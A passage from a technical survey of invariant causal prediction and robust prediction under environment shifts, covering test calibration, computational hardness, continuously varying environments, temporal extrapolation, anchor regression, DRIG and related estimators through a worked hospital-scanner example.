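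In a larger simulation with 1,000 covariates and four parents, Patel weakened parent activation in stages. Overlap with the true parents (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.41 when every environment acted on every parent to 0.15 when each parent changed in only one environment, and to 0.03 when the parents never changed. The method mostly missed true parents rather than including wrong variables. Patel did not test the effect of losing descendant activation in any of these experiments.

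### When the test rejects too often

The guarantee of invariant causal prediction depends on a test that rejects the true parents no more often than its nominal rate. Patel measured the rejection rates of several tests that allow nonlinear relationships, using ten covariates, 2,000 observations, five environments and a nominal false rejection rate of 0.05. The table shows how often each test falsely rejected the true parents for three forms of the mechanism of Y, and how often it correctly rejected a set that contained the parents and one descendant.

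| Test | Linear | Nonlinear, unbounded | Nonlinear, levels off | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare residuals among cases with similar predicted Y | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.240 | 0.81 |
| Generalised covariance measure | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.00 |
| Flexible regression, no grouping | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.160 | 0.86 |
| Flexible regression, compare cases with similar covariates | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.28 |

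The test in the first row is badly calibrated because it groups cases by their predicted value of Y, and patients with the same predicted severity can have very different covariates. If the regression is slightly wrong in some regions, and one hospital has more patients there, that hospital's residuals will differ from the others' even though the mechanism is the same. The generalised covariance measure, which is also badly calibrated, requires predicting the environment from the covariates. When interventions are strong, the covariates nearly determine which environment a case came from, and the approximation behind the test becomes inaccurate.

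Invariance is most informative when environments differ greatly, but then few cases are comparable across environments. Patel chose the test in the last row, which is much better calibrated but still rejects slightly too often. It also usually fails to detect a descendant when the parents are already in the set.

With a false rejection rate of 0.493, the theorem guarantees only a probability of at least 0.507 that the answer contains no false parents. The actual error rate may be lower, since a test that rejects everything returns nothing, and so no false parents. But even with the better test, the intersection contained an average of 0.38 false parents in Patel's simulations with 1,000 covariates and 1,000 observations. It contained none with 2,000 observations, though there were only eight runs at each size.

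### Why prediction may call for more than the parents

Someone who wants accurate predictions has no reason to discard an effect of Y that behaves the same way everywhere. Suppose the hospitals also record a blood test, X3 := Y + N3, where N3 is independent standard normal noise. The test works identically in every hospital, while exposure and scanner calibration vary. The invariant sets are then {X1} and {X1, X3}, and invariant causal prediction returns only exposure.

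The larger set predicts better. The blood test has the same form as a scanner reading with c = 1, so adding it to exposure halves the error, from 1 to 0.5. Adding the scanner reading lowers the error further, but only in hospitals with similar scanners. These are the errors of predictors learned at c = 1:

| Covariates used | New hospital with c = 1 | New hospital with c = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1 | 1 |
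| Exposure and blood test | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exposure, blood test and reading | 0.33 | 1.67 |

Niklas Pfister and colleagues call {X1, X3} the stable blanket of Y. To construct it from a graph, one first removes every direct effect of Y that the environment acts on, along with all descendants of those effects. Among the covariates that remain, the stable blanket is the smallest set that makes the others irrelevant for predicting Y. It may include parents of Y, effects of Y, and other causes of those effects. If the environment acts on none of Y's direct effects, the stable blanket is the same as the Markov blanket, the smallest set that makes all other covariates irrelevant for predicting Y.

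Stabilised regression does not require the causal graph. It fits regressions on many subsets of the predictors and averages those that are accurate and stable across environments.

The blood test violates descendant activation, which is an advantage here. But a predictor that uses the test works only if the next hospital has an equivalent one, which the causal predictor does not require.

### The cost of searching

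With d covariates there are 2^d subsets, so 20 covariates give more than a million. The search can stop early if the empty set passes or if two accepted sets share no covariates, since the answer is then empty. Finding a non-empty answer generally requires testing every subset. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the subsets or preselecting covariates, as they did for yeast. This preserves a guarantee only if the size limit is at least the number of true parents and preselection rarely drops one of them.

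A better search algorithm would not remove the problem in general. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that even a simplified version of the task is NP-hard. The simplified task is to decide, from the exact covariances in two environments, whether some non-empty set of covariates has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both. An algorithm for this task whose running time grows only polynomially with d would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

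The proof starts from a standard logic puzzle, in which each of several variables must be set to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Gu and colleagues convert any such puzzle into two covariance matrices, so that each solution of the puzzle corresponds to one invariant set. A fast method for finding invariant sets would therefore also solve these puzzles quickly.

Finding the best invariant predictor remains computationally hard even when the data are guaranteed to determine it, or when the environments differ widely. In ordinary variable selection, fast methods such as the lasso can predict well despite choosing some wrong variables. For invariant prediction, however, Gu and colleagues show that no fast algorithm can guarantee a reasonable error in general, unless all NP problems have fast solutions. These are worst-case results, and many real datasets may be much easier.

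### Newer estimators and their assumptions

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, replace the separate tests with one objective. For a vector of coefficients β, it is

$$\sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - \beta^\top X)^2\big] + \gamma \sum_{j:\,\beta_j \neq 0}\ \sum_e \Big(\mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - \beta^\top X)X_j\big]\Big)^2.$$

The first term is the total prediction error. The second penalises any correlation between the residuals and a covariate that the predictor uses, so it is zero only if β is the best linear predictor from those covariates in every environment. A large γ therefore restricts the estimator to sets of covariates whose coefficients do not change between environments, and the first term selects the most accurate of these sets.

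This estimator can succeed where invariant causal prediction returns nothing. If two hospitals differ only in calibration, with c = 1 and c = 2, both the empty set and {X1} are invariant. The total error is 4 for the empty set and 2 for exposure, so the estimator selects exposure. Fan and colleagues prove that it finds the right coefficients if including any misleading covariate would make the coefficients differ between environments. Two environments may be enough, and they need not act on the parents. In the blood test example, the estimator would keep the blood test, so the set it selects is not always the set of parents.

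The estimator's condition can fail because it compares only coefficients. If the calibrations are 1 and 0.5, the slope of severity on the reading is 2/3 in both hospitals, and the total error of predicting from the reading is 2, the same as from exposure, so the estimator cannot distinguish the two predictors. The residual variances when predicting from the reading do differ between the hospitals, at 2/3 and 4/3, and the tests of Peters and colleagues check them. Gu and colleagues give a similar example of the failure.

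Environment invariant least squares needs less data than earlier general methods, but it is not fast. The guarantees apply to the global minimum of the objective, and finding that minimum takes a search that grows exponentially with the number of covariates. Faster estimators require further assumptions:

- Gu and colleagues penalise each covariate according to how much predictions vary between environments when it joins small sets of other covariates. This makes the optimisation easy once the penalties are known. The estimator finds the invariant coefficients if small sets are enough to reveal every misleading covariate. Otherwise it must examine larger sets, and the cost rises again.
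- The causal Dantzig estimator has a closed-form solution and tolerates some hidden variables. It assumes that all equations are linear and that environments only add disturbances to the covariates, so it does not cover a new scanner calibration.

Madaleno, Sand and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction*, avoid the subset search by fitting one regression with all the covariates. Each covariate has a separate coefficient in each environment, and the model assumes that these coefficients come from a common distribution. A covariate counts as invariant if its coefficients are clearly different from zero and vary little between environments. To measure the variation, the researchers write δ_j^e for the difference between the coefficient of covariate j in environment e and its overall mean, and compute the pooling factor

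$$1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}_e\big(\mathbb{E}[\delta_j^e]\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}_e(\delta_j^e)\big]},$$

where the expectations are over the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. They prove that, as data accumulate, this tends to 1 if the coefficient is the same in all environments and to 0 otherwise.

In simulations with 3 to 20 variables, the running time of the Bayesian method grew much more slowly than that of invariant causal prediction. It also missed causes less often. In a simulation of how long buses wait at stops, with 500 observations per stop, it found both true causes, the numbers of passengers boarding and alighting, while invariant causal prediction found only boarding. For seven of ten target genes from the yeast data, it selected the gene that an earlier analysis had reported, and invariant causal prediction did so for six. The Bayesian method could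 consider 200 candidate genes per target, compared with ten for invariant causal prediction.

The method is fast because it judges covariates one at a time, but invariance is a property of sets of covariates. Judging them separately did no harm in the bus simulation, because none of the covariates was an effect of the waiting time, but it would cause an error in the hospital example. When the regression includes both covariates, the coefficient of exposure is 0.5 at c = 1 and 0.2 at c = 2. The pooling factor of exposure would tend to 0, and the method would reject exposure, the only parent of severity, because the scanner changed.

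## Environments that vary continuously

The environment node E can take continuous values, such as a date, a temperature, a dose or a location. Its arrows still mark the mechanisms that change, and a set S of covariates is still invariant if Y ⊥ E | X_S. Nearby values of E can also help predict what happens in a new environment. For example, a scanner at 21 degrees probably behaves much as it does at 20 and 22, whereas the name of a new hospital does not help predict how its scanner behaves.

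When E is continuous, each value may occur only once. For example, if every patient has a different scan time, each environment contains one patient, which is too few to fit a regression.

### A scanner that drifts

Suppose the calibration c of a hospital's scanner drifts, so that c = u at time u, and nothing else changes. The best prediction of severity from exposure (X1) and the reading (X2) at time u is (X1 + uX2)/(1 + u²). As u goes from 0 to 2, the coefficient of exposure falls from 1 to 0.2, while the coefficient of the reading rises from 0 to 0.5 and then falls to 0.4. The regression on exposure alone does not change, so {X1} is invariant but {X1, X2} is not. Checking this by comparing separate regressions would require many patients at each moment.

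A common solution is to cut E into bins and treat each bin as one environment. If scans are spread evenly from u = 0 to u = 2, two equal bins give these coefficients for exposure and the reading:

| Bin | Best at the start | Best at the end | Fitted to the whole bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| u from 0 to 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.82 and 0.35 |
| u from 1 to 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.34 and 0.44 |

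Neither fitted pair is the best predictor at any moment, because each bin mixes many calibrations. The average error is only slightly higher here, at 0.58 instead of 0.55. But suppose the calibration follows room temperature, which rises and falls the same way every day, and the analyst uses days as bins. Every day then contains the same mixture of calibrations, so {X1, X2} appears invariant. Shorter bins would reveal the change but contain fewer patients.

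If Y is independent of E given X_S, it is also independent of the bin given X_S, because the bin is a function of E. Binning therefore does not make a valid test of invariance reject the true parents too often, and invariant causal prediction keeps its guarantee. However, the method may accept sets that it should reject, which can mislead an analyst who predicts from the largest accepted set. Binning also discards order if the bins are treated as mere labels. The analyst then cannot use a steady rise in calibration across them.

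### Testing independence from a continuous environment

Invariant causal prediction only needs a test of Y ⊥ E | X_S, and some of these tests accept a continuous E. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, compared six tests that allow nonlinear relationships:

| Test | Procedure | Accepts continuous E |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel conditional independence | Use measures of similarity between observations to look for dependence between Y and E that X_S does not explain | yes |
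| Residual prediction | Regress Y on flexible functions of X_S, then try to predict the residuals from E and X_S | yes |
| Invariant environment prediction | Predict E from X_S, then from X_S and Y, and compare the accuracy on new cases | yes |
| Invariant target prediction | Predict Y from X_S, then from X_S and E, and compare the accuracy on new cases | yes |
| Invariant residual distribution | Fit one regression to the pooled data and compare the residuals between environments | no |
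| Invariant conditional quantile prediction | Estimate quantiles of Y given X_S and check whether Y exceeds them equally often in every environment | no |

In the drifting scanner example, {X1} passes the third test because exposure contains no information about the time of the scan, and adding severity does not help. The ratio of the reading to severity is close to u when severity is large, so adding severity to exposure and the reading improves the estimate of u, and {X1, X2} fails.

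Invariant target prediction can miss a change in the spread of Y. If Y := X² + E·N, where N is noise with mean zero, the environment changes the spread of Y but not its mean, so the test detects nothing. The residual distribution test can miss a relationship that reverses. If c = 1 in one hospital and c = −1 in another, the pooled regression of severity on the reading has slope zero. The residuals are then the severities, which have the same distribution in both hospitals.

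Without further assumptions, no test can detect violations of conditional independence and also keep its false rejection rate at the nominal level. Heinze-Deml and colleagues point out that all six tests assume that Y depends on X_S in some simple way.

Their experiments used only categorical environments, so they provide only indirect evidence about continuous ones. They ran 27,478 simulations with a graph of six variables, three environments and between 100 and 5,000 observations. With each of the six tests, the method returned a false parent in about 5% of cases or fewer, as intended, but it often missed true parents. The average overlap between the returned and true sets of parents, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at most about a third for a target with one parent and a tenth for a target with three.

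For one target, the overlap fell when the sample grew from 2,000 to 5,000, because small errors in the regression became statistically significant and the tests rejected the true parents. The most consistent test compared residual distributions, which requires a categorical E. For a continuous E, Heinze-Deml and colleagues tentatively suggested the residual prediction test with randomly generated functions of the covariates.

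Heinze-Deml and colleagues also studied national fertility rates, with continents as environments and nine covariates. The method accepted three sets of covariates with no variable in common, so it returned the empty set. But every accepted set contained either infant mortality or under-five mortality. If the assumptions hold and the test accepted the true parents, at least one of these two must be a parent of the fertility rate. They call such a group a defining set.

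To check the predictions, they left out one continent at a time and predicted how fertility in its countries changed between 1973 and 2008. The causal intervals were designed to contain the true change in at least 80% of countries, and did so in 88%. Intervals from a random forest, a standard flexible regression method, using all the covariates contained it in only 61%. Part of the difference arises because the causal intervals combine those of all accepted models, which makes them wider. The researchers mention time as an alternative environment variable but did not try it.

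### Modelling the drift

One can also estimate how the relationship changes. A varying-coefficient model lets each regression coefficient be a function of E:

$$Y = b_1(E)\,X_1 + b_2(E)\,X_2 + \text{noise}.$$

A regression that gives the most weight to patients scanned near u can estimate the coefficients at u. This works if the coefficients change little across the window around u in which patients receive weight. A wide window mixes different calibrations, as a bin does, but a narrow one contains few patients.

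The method works well when drift is slow. Suppose that at u = 1 an analyst fits a regression to many scans from u = 0.8 onwards. The regression's error at u = 1 is about 0.503, compared with 0.5 for the best predictor.

An abrupt change violates the smoothness assumption. Suppose that the calibration has been constant at 1, and the hospital then installs a scanner with c = −1. An analyst who keeps refitting the regression to a window of recent scans gets these errors for new patients:

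| Share of the window from the new scanner | Error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 |
| 25% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 0.71 |
| 100% | 0.5 |

The causal predictor has a constant error of 1, so it is better until half the window comes from the new scanner. A shorter window recovers sooner but gives noisier estimates at all times. An analyst who knows when the scanner was installed can start a new window on that date.

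*Invariant Subspace Decomposition* (Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister, 2024) reduces how much must be re-estimated by splitting the coefficient vector into a constant part, estimated from all past data, and a changing part, estimated from recent data. In the paper's two-covariate example, both coefficients drift, but 0.5 times the first plus 0.87 times the second is always 2. In a simulation with ten covariates, the constant part had seven dimensions, so the method had to estimate only three numbers, instead of ten, from each window of 30 recent observations. It predicted better than a regression fitted to the recent window alone.

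This constancy differs from that of an invariant set. For the drifting scanner, no weighted sum of the two coefficients stays fixed, so the method of Lazzaretto and colleagues would find no constant part if it used both covariates, even though exposure alone is an invariant set. In other cases, their method can find a constant part even though the regression on every subset of the covariates changes. The method requires the corresponding combinations of covariates to be uncorrelated with the rest at all times, including future ones.

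Huang and colleagues estimate how a whole mechanism drifts, rather than only its linear coefficients. They use kernels, functions that measure how similar two observations are, and multiply a kernel for the parents' values by a kernel for time. An observation therefore contributes most to the estimate for given parent values at time u when its own parent values and time are close to these. This avoids cutting the data into windows, but the width of the time kernel plays a similar role to window length and must be estimated from the data.

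The distribution of the parents may drift as well. To separate the two changes, Huang and colleagues combine the mechanism at each time with the same pooled distribution of the parents:

$$\tilde P(V, \mathrm{PA} \mid E = u) = P(V \mid \mathrm{PA}, E = u)\,P(\mathrm{PA}).$$

Any difference between two times must then come from a change in V's mechanism. If V is the scanner reading, a month with sicker patients does not look like a change in the scanner's calibration.

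The estimated drifts can also identify the direction of an arrow when every mechanism changes, where counting changed factors fails. Suppose the variance s of severity and the calibration c drift independently. In the true factorisation, P(Y) depends only on s and P(X2 | Y) only on c. In the reverse factorisation, the reading has variance c²s + 1 and the slope of severity on the reading is cs/(c²s + 1), so both factors depend on both s and c. Huang and colleagues measure how strongly the two factors change together in each factorisation and choose the direction with the weaker dependence.

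This fails if the two mechanisms share a trend, for instance because patients get sicker in the same years that the scanner deteriorates. If the dependence is strong in both directions, Huang and colleagues infer a hidden common influence and leave the edge undirected.

Huang and colleagues also rely on smoothness to handle hidden causes. With one patient at each time, every hidden variable is constant within its environment, so requiring constancy no longer excludes anything. They therefore require hidden causes to be smooth functions of time whose slopes do not change rapidly. This excludes patients' incomes, which jump from one patient to the next, and a treatment policy introduced overnight.

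### Continuous Invariance Learning

A third approach trains a neural network to compute features Φ(X) for which Y ⊥ E | Φ(X). Lin, Zhou and colleagues developed it in *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) because earlier methods compare estimates from separate environments, and those estimates are unreliable when each environment contains few observations.

They analyse a method called REx, which penalises differences in average loss between environments. Consider a stable feature, whose expected loss is the same everywhere, and an unstable one, whose expected loss has variance σ_R² across environments. Let σ_v² and σ_s² be the variances of individual losses for the stable and unstable features. With m observations per environment, the measured average losses have variance

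$$\frac{\sigma_v^2}{m}\ \text{ for the stable feature,} \qquad \sigma_R^2 + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{m}\ \text{ for the unstable one.}$$

If m is large, the stable feature has the smaller penalty. If m = 1, the unstable feature has the smaller expected penalty whenever σ_v² − σ_s² exceeds σ_R². Lin and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the noise, that REx fails with probability at least one quarter when there are enough environments. Their threshold for the number of environments is a multiple of √n for n observations, although the variances above suggest a multiple of n.

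An experiment on 50,000 images of coloured digits split two environments into more and more parts. With 1,024 parts, REx classified 51.7% of test images correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The method proposed in the same paper achieved 67.2%. Merging neighbouring environments into bins would increase m, but a good choice of bins depends on how fast the unstable feature changes, which the analyst usually does not know.

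Continuous Invariance Learning reverses the comparison. There may be thousands of values of E with one observation each, but a classification task has only a few values of Y with many observations each. The method therefore predicts E:

$$\min_{w,\Phi,h}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(w(\Phi(X)), Y\big) + \lambda\Big\{\big(h(\Phi(X)) - E\big)^2 - \big(g(\Phi(X), Y) - E\big)^2\Big\}\Big].$$

The classifier w predicts Y from the features, and ℓ is its loss. The function h predicts E from the features alone, while g also uses Y. The expression in braces measures how much Y improves the prediction of E, and λ weights this penalty. Invariant environment prediction uses the same idea, but here it guides the training of the features. The features may still contain information about E. For example, exposure may rise over the years and remain a good feature, as long as severity does not improve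 the estimate of the year once exposure is known.

A penalty of zero guarantees less than independence. Lin and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}[E \mid \Phi(X)] = \mathbb{E}[E \mid \Phi(X), Y],$$

which concerns only the mean of E. Suppose a scanner works best at its design temperature and deteriorates equally on either side, so that c = 1 − u², with u spread evenly from −1 to 1. The data at u and −u have the same distribution, so the best estimate of u is always 0, whatever the features and Y. The penalty is then zero for every set of features, although the calibration varies between 0 and 1. Predicting u² as well as u would reveal the change.

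Lin and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and with several methods for invariant or robust prediction, most of which they tried both with and without bins. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in new environments:

| Task | Environment variable | Ordinary training | Best competitor | Continuous Invariance Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, linear change | simulated index | 25.3 | 55.4 | 61.0 |
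| Simulated data, wave-like change | simulated index | 36.2 | 69.9 | 76.3 |
| Coloured digits, linear change | simulated index | 13.5 | 50.1 | 57.2 |
| Coloured digits, wave-like change | simulated index | 16.1 | 55.0 | 59.5 |
| House prices | year of construction | 73.9 | 75.4 | 79.3 |
| Insurance fraud | customer's age | 72.8 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| Load on cloud servers | minute of the day | 57.4 | 66.5 | 71.3 |

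The new method comes first in every row, but some of the leads are uncertain. Its accuracy on the coloured digits had a standard deviation of about 7 to 9 points between runs and stayed well below the 75% that is possible using the digit's shape alone. The results for house prices and cloud servers are much more stable. However, the competing methods that needed bins were tested with only one choice of bins on each real dataset, such as decades for houses and hours for servers, and they might have done better with other bins.

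Invariance also lowered accuracy on the server data in environments like those used for training, where the new method was right in 81% of cases and ordinary training in 90%.

A more recent method, from *Towards OOD Generalization in Dynamic Graphs via Causal Invariant Learning* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), does not need a recorded E. It is designed for networks that change over time, such as citation networks in which authors gradually move between fields. The method infers a probability distribution for the hidden environment from the parts of the network that it does not classify as causal. It then draws many continuous values from this distribution and trains the predictor to perform well under all of them. This can only protect against future environments that resemble the sampled ones.

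### Extrapolating along the environment variable

Continuous Invariance Learning discards information whose relationship to Y changes with E. A varying-coefficient model keeps that information and learns how the relationship changes. It needs only smoothness and enough nearby data to predict at a new temperature between two observed ones, but predicting at a future date also requires a rule for how the change continues.

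Suppose that an analyst has unlimited data on the drifting scanner from u = 0 to u = 2 and must predict severity at u = 4. Here are the errors if the drift continues and if an engineer has reset the calibration to 1:

| Predictor | Drift continues (c = 4) | Scanner reset (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure alone | 1 | 1 |
| One regression on all past data | 1.66 | 0.53 |
| Regression fitted at u = 2 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
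| Coefficients extrapolated in a straight line from u = 2 | 0.39 | 1.65 |
| Calibration extrapolated in a straight line | 0.06 | 1.14 |

Both extrapolations do much better than exposure alone if the drift continues, and worse if it does not. The last row also shows an advantage of modelling the mechanism. The calibration changes in a straight line, but the regression coefficients follow curves. It is therefore easier to extrapolate the calibration and then compute the coefficients than to extrapolate the coefficients themselves. (Anchor regression is a compromise between the two courses, since it limits the influence of E without removing it.)

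Machine-learning researchers usually extrapolate the predictor. *FreKoo++* (2026) defines the task as using past datasets, which may be unevenly spaced in time, to learn a function that gives a model's parameters at any future time. Such methods can succeed when the change is regular. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) tests this on two interlocking crescents of points that rotate by 18 degrees from one environment to the next. After training on 15 environments, its method classified over 97% of points correctly in the next five. A rival method fitted the training environments equally well and was accurate one step ahead, but was less accurate overall, so the fit to past environments did not show which method would extrapolate better.

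Real data seldom change so regularly. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested predictions of the future on news articles, academic papers, satellite images and a century of school yearbook photographs. Their simplest extrapolation continues the latest change in the parameters θ:

$$\tilde\theta = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{\theta_t - \theta_{t-\Delta t}}{\Delta t},$$

where α sets the size of the step. They also tried averaging past models, shrinking the latest model's parameters towards zero, and several methods for invariant prediction, though not Continuous Invariance Learning. No method consistently beat the latest model left unchanged. Shrinking helped with the language tasks but not with the others.

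The extrapolation did worse than the latest model. To find out why, Madaan and colleagues used future data to choose the best α for news summarisation at each date. It was often below 1 and sometimes negative, meaning that a step against the recent trend would have worked better than a step along it. Extrapolation is also difficult because neural networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions, so a change in parameters need not reflect a change in the world. Starting each model from the previous one kept successive parameters close together and improved the results, but not enough to make extrapolation worthwhile. Madaan and colleagues conclude that progress depends less on new algorithms than on finding reasonable assumptions about how the data-generating process evolves.

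## Trading causal stability against accuracy when shifts are limited

The causal predictor is the safest choice when environments can change the covariates without limit, but many real shifts are mild. In the hospital example, the predictor learned at c = 1 uses both exposure (X1) and the scanner reading (X2). It is more accurate than exposure alone for every calibration c between about 0.38 and 2.62.

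If an analyst knows how far calibrations can vary, they can find a predictor with a lower worst-case risk than either. Suppose all calibrations lie between 0.5 and 2. The reading is least informative at c = 0.5, where no predictor has an error below 0.8. The best predictor at that calibration, 0.8X1 + 0.4X2, has a lower error at every other calibration in the range, so it minimises the worst-case risk.

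| Calibration | 0.5X1 + 0.5X2 | 0.8X1 + 0.4X2 | X1 (causal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.5 | 2.48 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1 |

Analysts rarely know such a range in advance, so several methods use the training environments to estimate which kinds of shift to expect. The analyst then chooses how large a shift to guard against.

### Anchor regression

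Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, assume a linear model with hidden variables H:

$$\begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \\ H \end{pmatrix} = B \begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \\ H \end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon + MA.$$

The matrix B contains the variables' effects on one another, and ε is noise. The anchor A is an environment node in numerical form. It can be a set of yes-or-no columns for the hospitals or a continuous quantity such as room temperature. A is independent of the noise, and no other variable affects it. The matrix M determines how far A shifts each variable.

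For a linear predictor with coefficients b, the method splits the residual Y − bᵀX into the part P_A(Y − bᵀX) that a linear regression on A can predict, and the rest. If A is a hospital label, the predictable part is simply the average residual in each hospital. The method then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((I - P_A)(Y - b^\top X)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y - b^\top X)\big)^2\big],$$

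with all variables centred at zero. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this loss equals the worst-case risk of b over all environments that replace MA with a shift v in the set

$$C^\gamma = \big\{v : (w^\top v)^2 \le \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[(w^\top M A)^2] \text{ for every vector } w\big\}.$$

Because the model is linear, the residual is a weighted sum of the disturbances, wᵀ(ε + MA), with weights w that depend on b. The anchor predicts only the wᵀMA part. A new environment replaces this part with wᵀv and does not change wᵀε, so the error there is E[(wᵀε)²] + (wᵀv)². The largest value the second term can take is γE[(wᵀMA)²], which gives the loss above. The method therefore protects against shifts in the directions that A produced in training, up to √γ times their typical size.

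Suppose all scanners have c = 1, but each adds a constant offset to its readings. The offset is 1 for half the training patients and −1 for the other half, and nobody knows what it will be in the next hospital. For the predictor aX1 + bX2, the loss is

$$(1 - a - b)^2 + (1 - b)^2 + b^2 + \gamma b^2,$$

and the minimum is at b = 1/(2 + γ) and a = 1 − b. These are the errors in new hospitals:

| γ | Predictor | Offset 0 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 | Offset 4 |
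|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50X1 + 0.50X2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 0.67X1 + 0.33X2 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 0.83X1 + 0.17X2 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| ∞ | X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three values of γ correspond to familiar methods:

- With γ = 0, the method first removes the influence of A from all variables, so it compares patients only with others in the same hospital.
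- With γ = 1, it is ordinary least squares on the pooled data.
- As γ tends to infinity, it requires A to have no linear relationship with the residuals, where this is possible. Under the usual assumptions for instrumental variables, the result is the causal predictor.

The computation is also simple. With hospital labels, the analyst multiplies each hospital's average values by √γ, leaves the differences between its patients unchanged, and fits an ordinary regression. They need A for the training data but not for new patients.

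Even an analyst who knows the true causal effect may predict better with a finite γ. In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, X := A + H + N_X and Y := X + 2H + N_Y, where H and the noises are standard normal. In a new environment, X := 1.8 + H + N_X. The error there is 5 with the causal slope of 1, 4.66 with the least-squares slope of 1.67, and 4.28 with the slope of 1.29 from anchor regression with γ = 5.

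The guarantee also holds if A acts directly on Y or on hidden causes, although the limit for large γ is then not necessarily the causal coefficient. In a second example, the environment shifts a hidden cause, and the causal coefficient does worse than anchor regression with γ = 5 at every size of shift.

Anchor regression responds only to differences in averages. If hospitals differ only in calibration, the means of exposure, severity and the reading are all zero in every hospital, so every predictor has an average residual of zero in each one. The penalty is then zero, and the method returns the pooled regression for any γ.

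### Using changes in variance

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb's *Causality-oriented robustness* introduces Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG), a method that also uses differences in variance. DRIG assumes that the linear effects are the same in every environment, but the noise ε^e, including the noise in Y, can have a different distribution in each environment e. One reference environment, numbered 0, must have the smallest disturbances, meaning that the mean square of any weighted sum of the noises is at most as large there as in any other environment.

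Let R_e(b) be the mean squared error in environment e, and let ω_e be weights that sum to 1. DRIG minimises

$$R_0(b) + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e \big(R_e(b) - R_0(b)\big).$$

The residual is again a weighted sum wᵀε^e, so R_e(b) = wᵀS^e w, where S^e = E[ε^e(ε^e)ᵀ] contains the average squares and products of the noises. The objective is therefore the error in an environment whose noise has the matrix

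$$S^0 + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e (S^e - S^0).$$

The DRIG objective is also the worst-case risk over all environments whose noise is no larger than this in any direction. With γ = 0, DRIG uses only the reference environment, and with γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data. As γ grows, DRIG approaches the causal predictor if the environments disturb the covariates in every direction and never disturb Y or the hidden causes.

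Suppose two hospitals have c = 1 and no offsets, but the scanner noise has variance 1 in one and 3 in the other. With equal weights, DRIG's objective is the same function of a, b and γ as in the offset example. With γ = 4 it again gives 0.83X1 + 0.17X2, which here protects against noise variances up to 5. Anchor regression would not account for the difference between these hospitals because their average readings are the same. When environments differ only in their averages and the reference has no shift, the two methods are equivalent.

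A new calibration is still a problem. If two hospitals differ only in c, neither has smaller disturbances than the other in every direction, so neither can serve as the reference environment.

### Two arbitrary environments

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* removes the need for a reference environment. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues consider two environments that need not share a causal graph, and assume little more than that the variables have finite variances. They start from the difference between the errors in the two environments, R_1(β) − R_2(β), where β is the vector of coefficients. This difference may curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so it may have no minimum. But if the environments differ enough, it has exactly one stationary point, β*.

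Let G be the difference between the environments' matrices of average squares and products of the covariates. The researchers replace the negative eigenvalues of G with their absolute values, which turns every downward curve upwards. Writing |G| for the new matrix, they minimise

$$\tfrac12\big(R_1(\beta) + R_2(\beta)\big) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,(\beta - \beta^*)^\top |G|\,(\beta - \beta^*).$$

Here γ = 0 gives least squares with equal weight on each environment. The objective again exactly equals the worst-case risk over a set of distributions whose second moments may exceed the training average by an amount proportional to γ. As γ grows, the coefficients approach β*.

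The guarantee holds for this set, which may not include the real environments. For hospitals with c = 1 and c = 2, β* is (2, 0), so the method approaches the predictor 2X1. This predictor has an error of 2 in every hospital, so it is perfectly stable but no better than predicting the average severity for everyone.

For the limit to be causal, the mean of Y given its parents must also be linear and the same in both environments, and the average product of each covariate with the causal predictor's residual must be the same in both. For the scanner reading, that average product is c, so a recalibration, which changes c, violates the second condition. The condition holds if environments only add independent disturbances to the covariates. In a simulation of such environments with two covariates, the method approached the causal coefficients as γ grew. Anchor regression with an environment label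 did not, because requiring equal average residuals in two environments gives only one equation for two coefficients.

### Synthetic environments from one dataset

Yang and colleagues ask what an analyst can do with no environment labels at all. They assume that

$$Y := g_0(X) + \varepsilon,$$

where the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of the causal prediction g₀(X). The causal predictor then has the same mean squared error among patients with low predicted severity as among those with high predicted severity. A predictor that relies on effects of Y may not have this property.

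To check a predictor g, the method creates synthetic environments by reweighting the patients according to their predictions. For instance, one synthetic environment contains only the patients whose predicted severity is at most s. If R_g is the squared error of g, the penalty is

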